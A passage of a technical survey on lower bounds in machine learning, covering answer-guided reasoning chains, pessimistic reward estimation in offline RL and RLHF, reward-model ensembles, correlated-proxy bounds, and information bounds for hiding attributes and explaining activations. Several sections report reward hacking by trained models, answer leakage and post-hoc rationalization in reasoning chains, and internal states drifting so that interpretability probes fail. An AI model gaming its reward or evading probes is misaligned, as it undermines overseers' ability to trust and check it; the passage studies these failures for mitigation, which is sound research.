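Their remedy reverses the KL divergence. The ELBO trains $q$ on chains that $q$ itself writes, so a shortcut that scores well becomes more frequent. Zhou and colleagues instead minimize

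$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta(z \mid x, y)\,\|\,q(z \mid x, y)\big),$$

which they estimate with chains from the question-only model. Each chain gets a weight equal to the share of correct answers that follow it, and $q$ learns to reproduce the weighted chains. Since no chain in this training set had access to the answer, $q$ has no leaks to imitate. The drawback is that the method has nothing to learn from when every chain fails, which is when the hint would be most useful.

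A second safeguard, importance weighting, applies when $q$'s chains train the final model. Each chain's weight is its accuracy times the ratio $\pi_\theta(z \mid x)/q(z \mid x, y)$, which should be small for a chain that relies on the hint. This ratio is extremely noisy over thousands of tokens, so Zhou and colleagues take its geometric mean per token. That makes the weights usable but removes most of the protection. If a 2,000-token chain contains one leaked token with probability 1 under $q$ and 0.001 under the question-only model, the full ratio is 0.001 but the per-token mean is 0.997, so the chain keeps nearly all of its weight. Its accuracy factor is probably also high.

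In the main experiments, they trained $q$ once and had it write eight chains for each of about 17,000 math and coding problems. They kept the chain with the highest weight and added it to the original training data, which already contained a long chain from a stronger model for each problem. The average accuracies on five math benchmarks were:

| Model | Original chains only | With chains from $q$ |
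|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 51.4% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70.3% | 72.0% |

When the added chains came from a model that had not seen the answer, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 48.2%, worse than with the original chains alone. The hint therefore made the chains more useful. The gains also suggest that leaks did not dominate, because a model that had mainly learned to state answers early would be unlikely to improve on problems where it has no answer to copy. However, the gains don't show what share of the chains leaked. Rationalization is a real possibility, since one of the prompts for $q$ includes the instruction to "reverse-engineer the logical steps" from question to answer.

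### Mixing chains with and without the answer

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning*, take a different approach, which they call CoVRL. One model plays both roles, with different prompts. The question-only prompt asks for reasoning followed by the answer, while the other gives the answer first and asks for the reasoning afterwards. The approximate posterior averages the two at every token:

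$$p'(z_t) = \tfrac12\,\pi_\theta(z_t \mid z_{<t}, x) + \tfrac12\,q(z_t \mid z_{<t}, x, y).$$

Sampling from this average directly would complicate the software, so training samples each whole chain using one of the two prompts, chosen at random, and corrects for the difference with importance weights. The objective is the ELBO with $p'$ as the approximate posterior. Half the chains are sampled under test-time conditions, and the KL term pulls the two prompts' outputs closer together.

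Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on non-mathematical questions and compared several methods with the same settings. The scores are averages over nine benchmarks:

| Method | Answer visible while writing the chain | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 37.8% |
| JEPO, single-sample bound | Never | 46.5% |
| VeriFree | Never | 47.1% |
| RLPR | Never | 47.9% |
| RAVR | Always | 47.8% |
| CoVRL | Half the time | 50.2% |
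| CoVRL, KL weight cut to 0.1 | Half the time | 27.4% |

VeriFree maximizes the probability itself, so it has no gap, but it beat single-sample JEPO by only 0.6 points. This suggests that JEPO's gap did little if any harm on this data. However, the two methods also weight questions differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the gap's effect.

The last row is the best evidence that answer-guided chains are dangerous without a strong penalty. With a KL weight of 0.1, training lowered the model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 44.7% to 18.1%. Wen and colleagues saw the divergence between the two kinds of chain grow substantially, and they blame unstable training and the mismatch between training and test conditions. VAEs trained with a low KL weight had a similar mismatch. Leaked answers would explain the drop in accuracy, but Wen and colleagues did not count them.

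The share of chains that used the answer-first prompt also mattered. An even split worked best, and 90% worked better than 10%. At 10%, the chains became shorter during training. Wen and colleagues think this happened because training could not easily raise the reward and reduced the KL term instead. If they are right, training improved the bound by lowering this penalty as the chains got shorter.

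### Evidence of leaks and rationalization

*Multimodal Continuous Reasoning via Asymmetric Mutual Variational Learning* (2026) argues that posteriors like RAVR's use the answer as a shortcut, and that the question-only model then has to imitate reasoning based on information it won't have. It proposes adding a KL term in each direction, so that the posterior and the question-only model constrain each other. RAVR still matched the best question-only method in Wen and colleagues' comparison, so any such shortcut did not prevent it from learning.

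Direct measurements come from *distillation*, where a student model imitates chains written by another model. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) calls a chain "answer-first" if the correct answer appears in the first 20% of the reasoning. In one comparison on MATH-500, a student trained on chains written with the answer visible produced answer-first chains 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for a student trained on chains written without it. The chains written with the answer visible were shorter, but the student trained on them wrote longer chains at test time and scored worse. This is strong evidence that rationalization can pass from training data to a student. However, the students learned by plain imitation, without the KL penalties and weights that variational methods use to limit the damage.

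*Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that the chains stayed tied to the answer even when the model was told to ignore it. The paper proposes building an abstract outline of the solution first and then writing the chain from it.

### Whether the model uses its chains

Likelihood rewards remain in use in 2026. *GeneralThinker* (2026) rewards each chain with the log-probability of the correct answer, the same reward as in JEPO's first gradient term. One feature of RLPR seems designed to address unused chains. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes RLPR as subtracting the score that the answer gets without the chain, then clipping the difference, so a chain that leaves the score unchanged gets zero reward. But if training compares chains only with others for the same question, subtracting the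 same number from all their rewards doesn't change the chain's gradient, so any benefit there has to come from the clipping.

A more direct check is to swap in a chain from a different question and see whether the answer's probability falls. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) did this for 128 chains, using replacements of similar length. The average probability of the original answer dropped in every model tested, so the models were not simply using the chain as extra computing time. These models were trained with verifiable rewards, not on JEPO's bound or with answer-guided posteriors. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) cautions that rewarding correct answers does not ensure that the reasoning affects them. This is compatible with the swap results, which show an effect only in particular models.

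The closest evidence for models trained with answer-guided chains is about the quality of the text, and a well-written chain can still have no effect on the answer. Wen and colleagues had three language models grade reasoning on 100 questions before and after CoVRL training. Scores for factual accuracy, logical validity, coherence and usefulness all rose, by 0.04 to 0.37 points on a five-point scale.

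The swap test would detect a model that ignores its chain, which JEPO's bound might encourage, but not one that has learned to leak the answer into the chain. If a chain states the answer in its first line and then justifies it, replacing the chain removes the stated answer, so the answer's probability falls just as it would for a real derivation. To distinguish the two, researchers could delete every statement of the answer and keep the rest of the chain. The correct answer should still be likely if the remaining text derives it, but not if that text is filler.

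## Pessimistic estimates of reward and value

Designers can also use a lower bound to guard against errors in a learned reward. Suppose 1,000 policies all have a true value of 0, and each estimate of their value has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest is typically about 3.2 too high. Training a policy to maximize a learned reward has the same effect on a much larger scale, because it favors whatever the reward model overrates. *Pessimism* counters this by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate, so that the result lies below the true value.

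### The guarantee and its condition

Let $\hat J(\pi)$ be the estimated value of a policy, and suppose it differs from the true value $J(\pi)$ by at most $u(\pi)$ for every policy. Then $\hat J - u$ is a lower bound on $J$. If $\hat\pi$ maximizes this bound and $\pi^*$ is the best policy,

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\hat\pi) - u(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi^*) - u(\pi^*) \;\ge\; J(\pi^*) - 2u(\pi^*).$$

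The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle one holds because $\hat\pi$ maximizes the bound. The loss is at most twice the uncertainty at the best policy, however inaccurate the estimates are elsewhere. This is the earlier loss inequality with a gap between 0 and $2u$. Maximizing $\hat J$ alone could lose as much as $u(\pi^*) + u(\hat\pi)$, and the selected policy may well have a large uncertainty. If $u$ is the same for every policy, subtracting it does not change which policy is selected.

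The guarantee fails if $u$ is too small for even one bad policy:

| Policy | True value | Estimate | Assumed $u$ | Estimate minus $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

The estimate for B is off by 0.70, so the supposed lower bound is 0.60 above B's true value. Maximizing this bound selects B and loses 0.50, although the guaranteed maximum loss was 0.20. With a correct $u$ of 0.70, B would score 0.20 and A would be selected.

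*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2020) formalizes this condition by requiring that, with high probability, the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error. In one of its constructions, the penalty for an action that never appears in the data is at least the total reward the agent could still earn.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a policy only on recorded experience. Many methods learn a *Q-function*, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. They fit $Q(s,a)$ to the recorded reward plus the discounted Q-value of the action that the current policy would take in the next state. That action may not appear in the data. If its Q-value is too high, the policy shifts toward it and the error spreads to earlier states. An offline agent can't take the action and discover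 that it is worse than expected, as an online agent would.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the training loss that lowers the Q-values of actions the learned policy favors and raises those of actions in the data. If a table stores the Q-values, each update sets

$$Q(s,a) = \text{usual value} - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right),$$

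where $\pi_\beta$ is the policy that collected the data and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the data policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the new policy reverses them. The first action's Q-value rises by $0.75\alpha$ and the second's falls by $3\alpha$. Averaged over the new policy's choices, the estimate falls by $2.25\alpha$.

This average is always $\alpha$ times the *chi-squared divergence*,

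$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta) = \sum_a \frac{(\pi(a \mid s)-\pi_\beta(a \mid s))^2}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)},$$

which is never negative. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) therefore gives a lower bound on the policy's value in each state, but not on every Q-value. Leaving out the −1 would bound every Q-value, but more loosely.

The proof assumes that the data policy gives every action a nonzero probability and that $\alpha$ is large enough to outweigh the sampling error. The required $\alpha$ shrinks with more data, but it grows without limit as the learned policy approaches the data policy, because the penalty vanishes while the sampling error remains. For the full algorithm, the proof also assumes that the policy changes slowly. Kumar and colleagues extend the result to linear models and some neural networks, and leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

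They therefore tested the bound directly by subtracting each policy's actual return from its predicted value on three datasets for Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot:

| Dataset | CQL | Bound on every Q-value | Minimum of 2 Q-functions | Minimum of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert | −43 | −151 | 3.7 million | 24,050 |
| Mixed | −11 | −23 | 15 million | 2,470 |
| Medium | −7 | −157 | 26 trillion | 885,000 |

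CQL underestimated the return every time. Taking the minimum of several independently trained Q-functions is a standard precaution against overestimates, but it gave values that were far too high even with 20 Q-functions.

CQL helped most when the data came from several policies of different quality. On a mix of random and expert data for the two-legged Walker2d, it scored 91.1 on a normalized scale, while no earlier method exceeded 2.7. With data from a single policy, it was usually about as good as the best earlier method. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that CQL's performance fell as the share of random data rose, and attributed this to excessive conservatism. The share of expert data also shrank, which could explain some of the decline.

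MOPO, a method that Yu, Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2020, applies a penalty inside a learned simulator. It trains several neural networks on the dataset to predict the next state and reward, and each network also predicts how uncertain its answer is. The policy then trains on simulated steps with the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ is the largest uncertainty that any of the networks predicts. Suppose an unfamiliar move has a predicted reward of 2.0 and an uncertainty of 0.8, and a familiar one has 1.5 and 0.1. With $\lambda = 1$, their penalized rewards are 1.2 and 1.4, so the familiar move wins. If the penalty covers the effect of every simulator error, the simulated return is a lower bound on the real one. The networks' own uncertainty does not ensure this, since they can be confidently wrong about states far from the data.

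### Ensembles of reward models

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, and trains a language model to score well on it. After a while, the scores often keep rising while people like the responses less. This is called *overoptimization* or reward hacking.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared the mean of the five scores, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They used a seven-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgment and flipped 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement between people.

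Coste and colleagues' simplest test was *best-of-n sampling*, which generates $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest score. With up to 12,500 responses, neither the minimum nor the penalized mean showed any overoptimization, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. With those labels, ensembles improved the final true score by up to about 75% over the average single reward model. Under PPO, the two pessimistic scores reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

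*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three scores from one formula, $-\beta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{-r/\beta}]$, where the average is over the possible rewards $r$. A very large $\beta$ gives the mean, and a very small one gives the minimum. In between, the formula is approximately the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance. All of these depend on the spread of the scores, so none of them can detect an error that every model makes.

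### Errors that every reward model shares

The minimum is a lower bound only if at least one model does not overrate the response. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested how much reward models' errors differ. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data but disagreed about the responses that optimization produced, especially when the models came from different pretraining runs.

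Ensembles with different pretraining seeds worked better. On a summarization task with best-of-n sampling, a larger reward model scored the selected summary above the original model's summary 90% of the time when such an ensemble made the selection, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that shared one pretraining run and 85.3% for a single reward model. Taking the minimum score did worse overall than the other ways of combining scores, though it slightly beat the mean for the smaller summarization models.

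Reward hacking continued in all three tasks. Lists made up about 8% of the responses in the assistant training data, but about 50% after reinforcement learning, both for the ensemble and for three of its five members. Training for quality doubled the length of summaries, while training for factual accuracy made them shorter and removed their numbers with every member of the ensemble.

These runs used the mean, so they do not measure how the minimum would have performed. It might have limited the growth of lists, which only three members strongly encouraged. But it can't correct an error that all five share, as in this example:

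| Response | True reward | Five scores | Mean | Mean minus half the variance | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1.0 | 0.8, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.8 |
| Off-topic answer | 0.1 | 5.0, 0.1, 0.0, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.1 | −0.80 | 0.0 |
| Padded list | 0.3 | 1.5, 1.4, 1.6, 1.3, 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.49 | 1.3 |

One model badly overrates the off-topic answer, and both pessimistic scores correct for that. All five overrate the padded list, so its minimum score is 1.0 above its true reward and every method selects it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for large ensembles. If the models' errors average to zero, the trained policy approaches the one the true reward would produce, but if the models share a bias, it approaches the policy for the biased reward.

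Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles tend to underestimate uncertainty far from the training data, which is where optimization takes the policy. Preference data also determine only the *difference* between two responses' rewards, so each model's scores for a prompt can be shifted by a different constant. The ensemble's lowest score could therefore come from the model with the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by training each pair's scores to add up to roughly zero.

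### A lower bound from correlation

Instead of measuring disagreement, *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes that the learned or hand-written reward, called the *proxy*, has a correlation of $r > 0$ with the true reward on the behavior of some reference policy, such as the language model before RLHF. Outside that behavior, the two rewards can differ by any amount.

Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy. Let $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ be how much a new policy improves on the reference policy. Then

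$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big),$$

where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the states and actions that the two policies visit. The new policy must not visit anything that the reference policy never visits.

The proof uses the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain, which is the standardized proxy minus $r$ times the standardized true reward. Under the reference policy, this remainder has mean zero and variance $1-r^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching policies changes its mean by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The proxy's improvement therefore exceeds $r\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$ by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, and rearranging gives the bound.

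With $r = 0.8$, a proxy improvement of 1 and a divergence of 1 guarantee a true improvement of at least 0.5. If the divergence is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so improvement is not guaranteed. Like the trust-region penalty, this penalty keeps the policy close to a reference policy, but it guards against errors in the reward and its reference policy never changes.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared chi-squared and KL penalties in five environments. They applied each penalty either to the policy's choice of actions or to all the states and actions it visits. The table shows median true reward with the best penalty weight, and higher is better:

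| Penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
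| Reference policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than its reference. In the glucose task, where the policy gives insulin to simulated patients, including states in the penalty mattered far more than the choice of divergence, because slightly smaller doses look almost the same as the reference policy's actions but lead to very different blood sugar. For a language model that gives a single response, the penalties with and without states are equivalent. The chi-squared penalty beat KL there by 0.13, less than the KL results' standard deviation of 0.27 across random seeds. The "true" reward in that experiment was a larger reward model, which Laidlaw and colleagues found could itself be hacked.

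The experiments support using the penalty more than they support the guarantee. A KL divergence of 10 nats, modest for a policy trained with PPO, implies a chi-squared divergence of at least $e^{10}-1$, or about 22,000. With a correlation of $r = 0.8$, the proxy would have to improve by 89 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any true improvement. For RLHF, Laidlaw and colleagues tried penalty weights as low as a ten-thousandth of the proxy's standard deviation, far below the weight given by the theorem unless the correlation is almost perfect.

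### When the assumed correlation is wrong

Nobody can measure $r$ exactly without the true reward. Suppose a designer assumes it is 0.8, but the real correlation is 0.3. Suppose also that a policy multiplies each response's probability by one plus the response's standardized proxy reward, and that this factor is never negative. The policy's proxy improvement and divergence are then both 1. Its true improvement equals the real correlation, 0.3, which is below the supposed lower bound of 0.5. The bound fails, even though its proof is valid, because the designer assumed the wrong correlation.

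Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train against the worst reward with a given correlation to the proxy. This gives a tighter bound:

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; r\,\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \Delta_{\text{proxy}}^2}.$$

For the example with $r = 0.8$ and a divergence of 1, the guaranteed improvement rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The guarantee still depends on $r$, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose $r$. They tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return.

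They also found a practical flaw in the penalty. In tasks with many steps, training estimates the divergence with a neural network trained to distinguish the two policies' behavior. Laidlaw and colleagues' method updated this network too little, so the estimate was too low in places and the policy still visited states that the reference policy never did. More updates greatly reduced those visits. Because the uncertainty penalty is learned in this case, the policy can exploit its errors as it can exploit errors in the reward.

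In the paper's RLHF test, a reward-model ensemble improved only slightly on the reference policy's true reward. The ensemble also had a lower worst-case return than the proposed method, but this comparison favors the proposed method because it trains on worst-case return.

### Reward models trained to be pessimistic

A different approach builds the pessimism into the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) starts with an ordinary reward model and repeatedly selects its highest-scoring response out of 64. It then fine-tunes the reward model to lower the scores of these responses relative to those of a reference policy's responses, while still predicting the human preferences in the dataset. An overrated response should lose its high score unless the preference data support that score.

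They tested the method on summarization with one-billion-parameter models. A language model judged how often the trained policy's summary was better than a human-written one:

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The pessimistic reward model prevented the collapse that occurred without a KL penalty, but its best result was only 0.6 points above that of an ordinary reward model with the penalty. The lead was larger (98.3% versus 91.8%) on a task of writing positive movie reviews, where the true reward was available.

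Xu and colleagues prove that their selected policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. The proof assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward, and it applies only to policies that pick the best of $n$ responses. With 64 responses, such a policy is at most about 3.2 nats from the policy it samples from. The PPO policy moved 114 nats from the reference policy, so its good result is empirical and does not follow from the theorem.

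Other recent methods penalize distance from familiar data, so they don't rely on disagreement between reward models. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) lowers the reward when the reward model's internal representation of a response lies in a direction that was rare among the original model's responses. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) replaces best-of-n with sampling from the policy that maximizes the estimated reward minus a chi-squared penalty. Designers can then generate more candidates without also exploiting the reward model's errors more.

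### Improvements that pessimism blocks

The main objection to pessimism is that it treats unfamiliar good behavior the same as unfamiliar bad behavior. The guarantee permits this because it allows a loss of $2u(\pi^*)$, which is large if the estimate for the best policy is very uncertain. Adding a KL penalty to Xu and colleagues' pessimistic reward lowered the win rate from 40.8% to 36.0%, and they conclude that such penalties exclude good policies.

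Laidlaw and colleagues prove that their bound can miss an improvement even when the proxy and the true reward both rise. One of their constructions, with $r = 0.5$, works like this:

| Situation | Share under the reference policy | True reward | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A choice is available, policy chooses well | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| A choice is available, policy chooses badly | 1/3 | −1 | 0 |
| No choice is available | 1/3 | 0 | −1 |

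A policy that always chooses well raises the true reward by 0.82 standard deviations and the proxy by 0.41. Its chi-squared divergence is 2/3, so the bound on the true improvement is −0.60. No other policy has a positive bound either, so maximizing the bound leaves the reference policy unchanged. Liu and colleagues' tighter bound is also negative for the policy that always chooses well, at −0.41.

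Taking the minimum over many possible rewards can cause a similar deadlock. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) gives an example in which no response is good under every reward function that fits the data. The minimum is zero for both candidate responses, so it gives no reason to choose the good one.

Ruling out some of the possible rewards makes pessimism less strict but risks ruling out the true one. Liu and colleagues tried this by assuming the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration in traffic. This improved worst-case performance across such rewards, but the advantage shrank when the true reward depended on features missing from training.

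Collecting new feedback can reduce the uncertainty itself, so some methods replace the penalty for uncertain rewards with a bonus. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) describes algorithms that use such a bonus to make the model try unfamiliar responses, which people can then judge. If a response is bad, the new labels correct the overestimate. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which does not focus on such a bonus, simulated repeated rounds of feedback and retraining. Overoptimization decreased from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and some overoptimization remained.

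## Bounds on information: hidden attributes and natural-language explanations

Sometimes the target is how much one variable reveals about another. A designer may want an encoder's output to reveal a lot about what is in an image, or nothing about the race of a text's author. Mutual information, which He and colleagues tracked in their text autoencoders, measures this. It is the KL divergence between the variables' joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent, which works out as

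$$I(X;Y) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x,y)\,\|\,p(x)\,p(y)\big) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

The entropy $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after observing $Y$. Computing $H(X \mid Y)$ requires the true distribution of $X$ given $Y$, which designers rarely know.

### Prediction as a lower bound

They can train a predictor $q(x \mid y)$ instead. For any predictor,

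$$I(X;Y) = \underbrace{H(X) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(x \mid y)\big]}_{\text{lower bound}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x \mid y)\,\|\,q(x \mid y)\big)\Big]}_{\text{gap}}.$$

The Barber–Agakov lower bound on mutual information is the entropy of $X$ minus the predictor's log-loss, and the gap between the bound and the true value is the predictor's error. For an attribute that is equally likely to be yes or no, the entropy is $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. A predictor that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 has a log-loss of 0.11, so the two variables share at least 0.59 nats. A predictor that always answers 50-50 gives a bound of zero, but the information might still be there in a form the predictor can't use.

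### Contrastive learning

*Contrastive learning* raises a bound of this kind. It trains an encoder on two views of the same data, such as the top and bottom halves of an image, by making it pick the matching bottom half from $K$ candidates. A function $f$, the *critic*, scores each pair. The usual objective, InfoNCE, is

$$I(X;Y) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^K \log \frac{e^{f(x_i,y_i)}}{\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^K e^{f(x_i,y_j)}}\right].$$

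The matching pair also appears in the denominator with a weight of $1/K$, so the fraction is at most $K$ and the bound is at most $\log K$. With $K = 128$ candidates, the bound can't exceed 4.85 nats, even if the two halves share 10 nats of information. Proving that they share 10 nats would take at least 22,000 candidates.

In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) tested whether these methods work because they maximize information. They restricted the encoders to invertible functions, which lose no information, so every parameter setting had the same mutual information. The bound still rose during training on MNIST digits, entirely by closing the gap to the true value. As the gap closed, a linear classifier got better at recognizing digits from the encoder's output.

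They then trained another invertible encoder to make linear classification hard. A linear classifier did worse on its output than on raw pixels, even though both contained the same information. In a separate experiment, a flexible critic gave a tighter bound on mutual information than a simple one but produced a worse representation. The designers wanted features that a simple classifier could use. Mutual information doesn't measure that, but a loose bound with a simple critic happens to reward it.

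Aitchison and Ganev (2021), in *InfoNCE is a Variational Autoencoder*, point out that with the usual simple critic, the bound stays loose even with unlimited candidates. They show that in this limit the bound equals, up to a constant, the log-likelihood of a particular latent-variable model, and they consider this a better justification for InfoNCE. Sabby, Sui and colleagues (2025) still defend the information view in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization*, where they derive many current methods from a lower bound on mutual information, under assumptions they describe as idealized.

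### Removing an attribute with an adversary

To hide an attribute, designers often train an encoder against an *adversary*, a classifier that tries to predict the attribute from the encoder's output. The encoder learns to do its main task while raising the adversary's loss. This lowers a lower bound on the information the output carries about the attribute, just as policy training on the ELBO lowers a lower bound on the log-likelihood of bad responses. The information can therefore stay the same while the gap between it and the bound grows.

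This can fail badly. Suppose the encoder outputs two bits. The first is random, and the second equals the first if the attribute is "no" and differs from it if the attribute is "yes". Each bit alone reveals nothing about the attribute, and a linear classifier trained on the log-loss can do no better than answer 50-50 every time, even though comparing the two bits always reveals the attribute.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, checked for leftover information in networks that classified tweets. One main task was to predict whether a tweet had contained a positive or negative emoji, and another was to predict whether it mentioned another user. The attributes to hide were the author's race (which the dataset inferred from wording and location), gender and age. After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the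 *attacker*, on its output. It had the same architecture as the adversary. Guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| Main task | Hidden attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, adversary in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The adversary scored near 50% in every case. On the sentiment task it scored 49.0%, while the attacker reached 59.7% on new tweets, so anyone who relied on the adversary would have wrongly concluded that the attribute was gone.

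By a standard inequality, a classifier accuracy of 56.0% on a balanced attribute implies that at least 0.007 nats of information remain, and an accuracy of 64.5% implies at least 0.043 nats. Both amounts are small, but they are lower bounds, and a better attacker might find more.

The attacker found the attribute using the same design as the adversary, so the adversary's design was not too simple for the task. The adversary may have lagged behind the changing encoder, as encoders lag behind decoders in posterior collapse. Elazar and Goldberg tried restarting the adversary at intervals and giving it a head start, but neither helped. Using five adversaries at once reduced the attacker's accuracy on race to 54.8% in the sentiment task, but with ten the model could no longer learn the main task. Elazar and Goldberg suspect that part of the leak comes from rare words, which get few updates.

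Later work found a similar failure without any adversary. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, fitted linear classifiers called *probes* to a language model's internal states and then continued training the model. Within 1,500 steps, the probes' accuracy fell nearly to chance. A simple linear correction restored it in all nine cases tested, so the information was still there.

Guaranteeing that information has been removed requires an upper bound on what remains. The rate that Alemi and colleagues measured in autoencoders is such a bound, since it limits how much a noisy encoder's output can reveal about the input, including any of its attributes. Lowering the rate removes information, including some that the main task needs.

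### How a natural-language autoencoder works

Inside a language model, each token has an *activation* at every layer, a list of thousands of numbers that encodes what the model has computed so far. In May 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published a way to put activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models, both built from the one under study:

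- The *verbalizer* receives an activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
- The *reconstructor* reads only that text and tries to reproduce the activation.

Here the text does the job of the latent vector in an ordinary autoencoder. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the text and $\hat h(z)$ the reconstruction, both models train to reduce

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h(z)\|^2.$$

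The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with the negative error as its reward. For open models, the algorithm is GRPO. The studied model doesn't change.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the *fraction of variance explained*, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always outputting the average activation and 1 if its reconstructions are perfect. Their autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8.

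### From reconstruction error to information

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't connect this error to a bound on information. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, do so briefly, and the steps are short. Training scales every activation to length 1, and in Lek and colleagues' version the reconstruction also has length 1. Let the predictor be a bell-shaped distribution on the sphere of such vectors, centered on the reconstruction:

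$$q(h \mid z) = C_\kappa\, e^{\kappa\, \hat h(z)\cdot h},$$

where $\kappa$ sets how concentrated it is and $C_\kappa$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For vectors of length 1, $\hat h \cdot h = 1 - \tfrac12\|h-\hat h\|^2$. Putting this into the prediction bound gives

$$I(h;z) \;\ge\; H(h) + \log C_\kappa + \kappa - \frac{\kappa}{2}\,L.$$

The studied model is frozen, so the entropy of its activations is fixed. Reducing the reconstruction error therefore always raises a lower bound on the information that the text carries about the activation.

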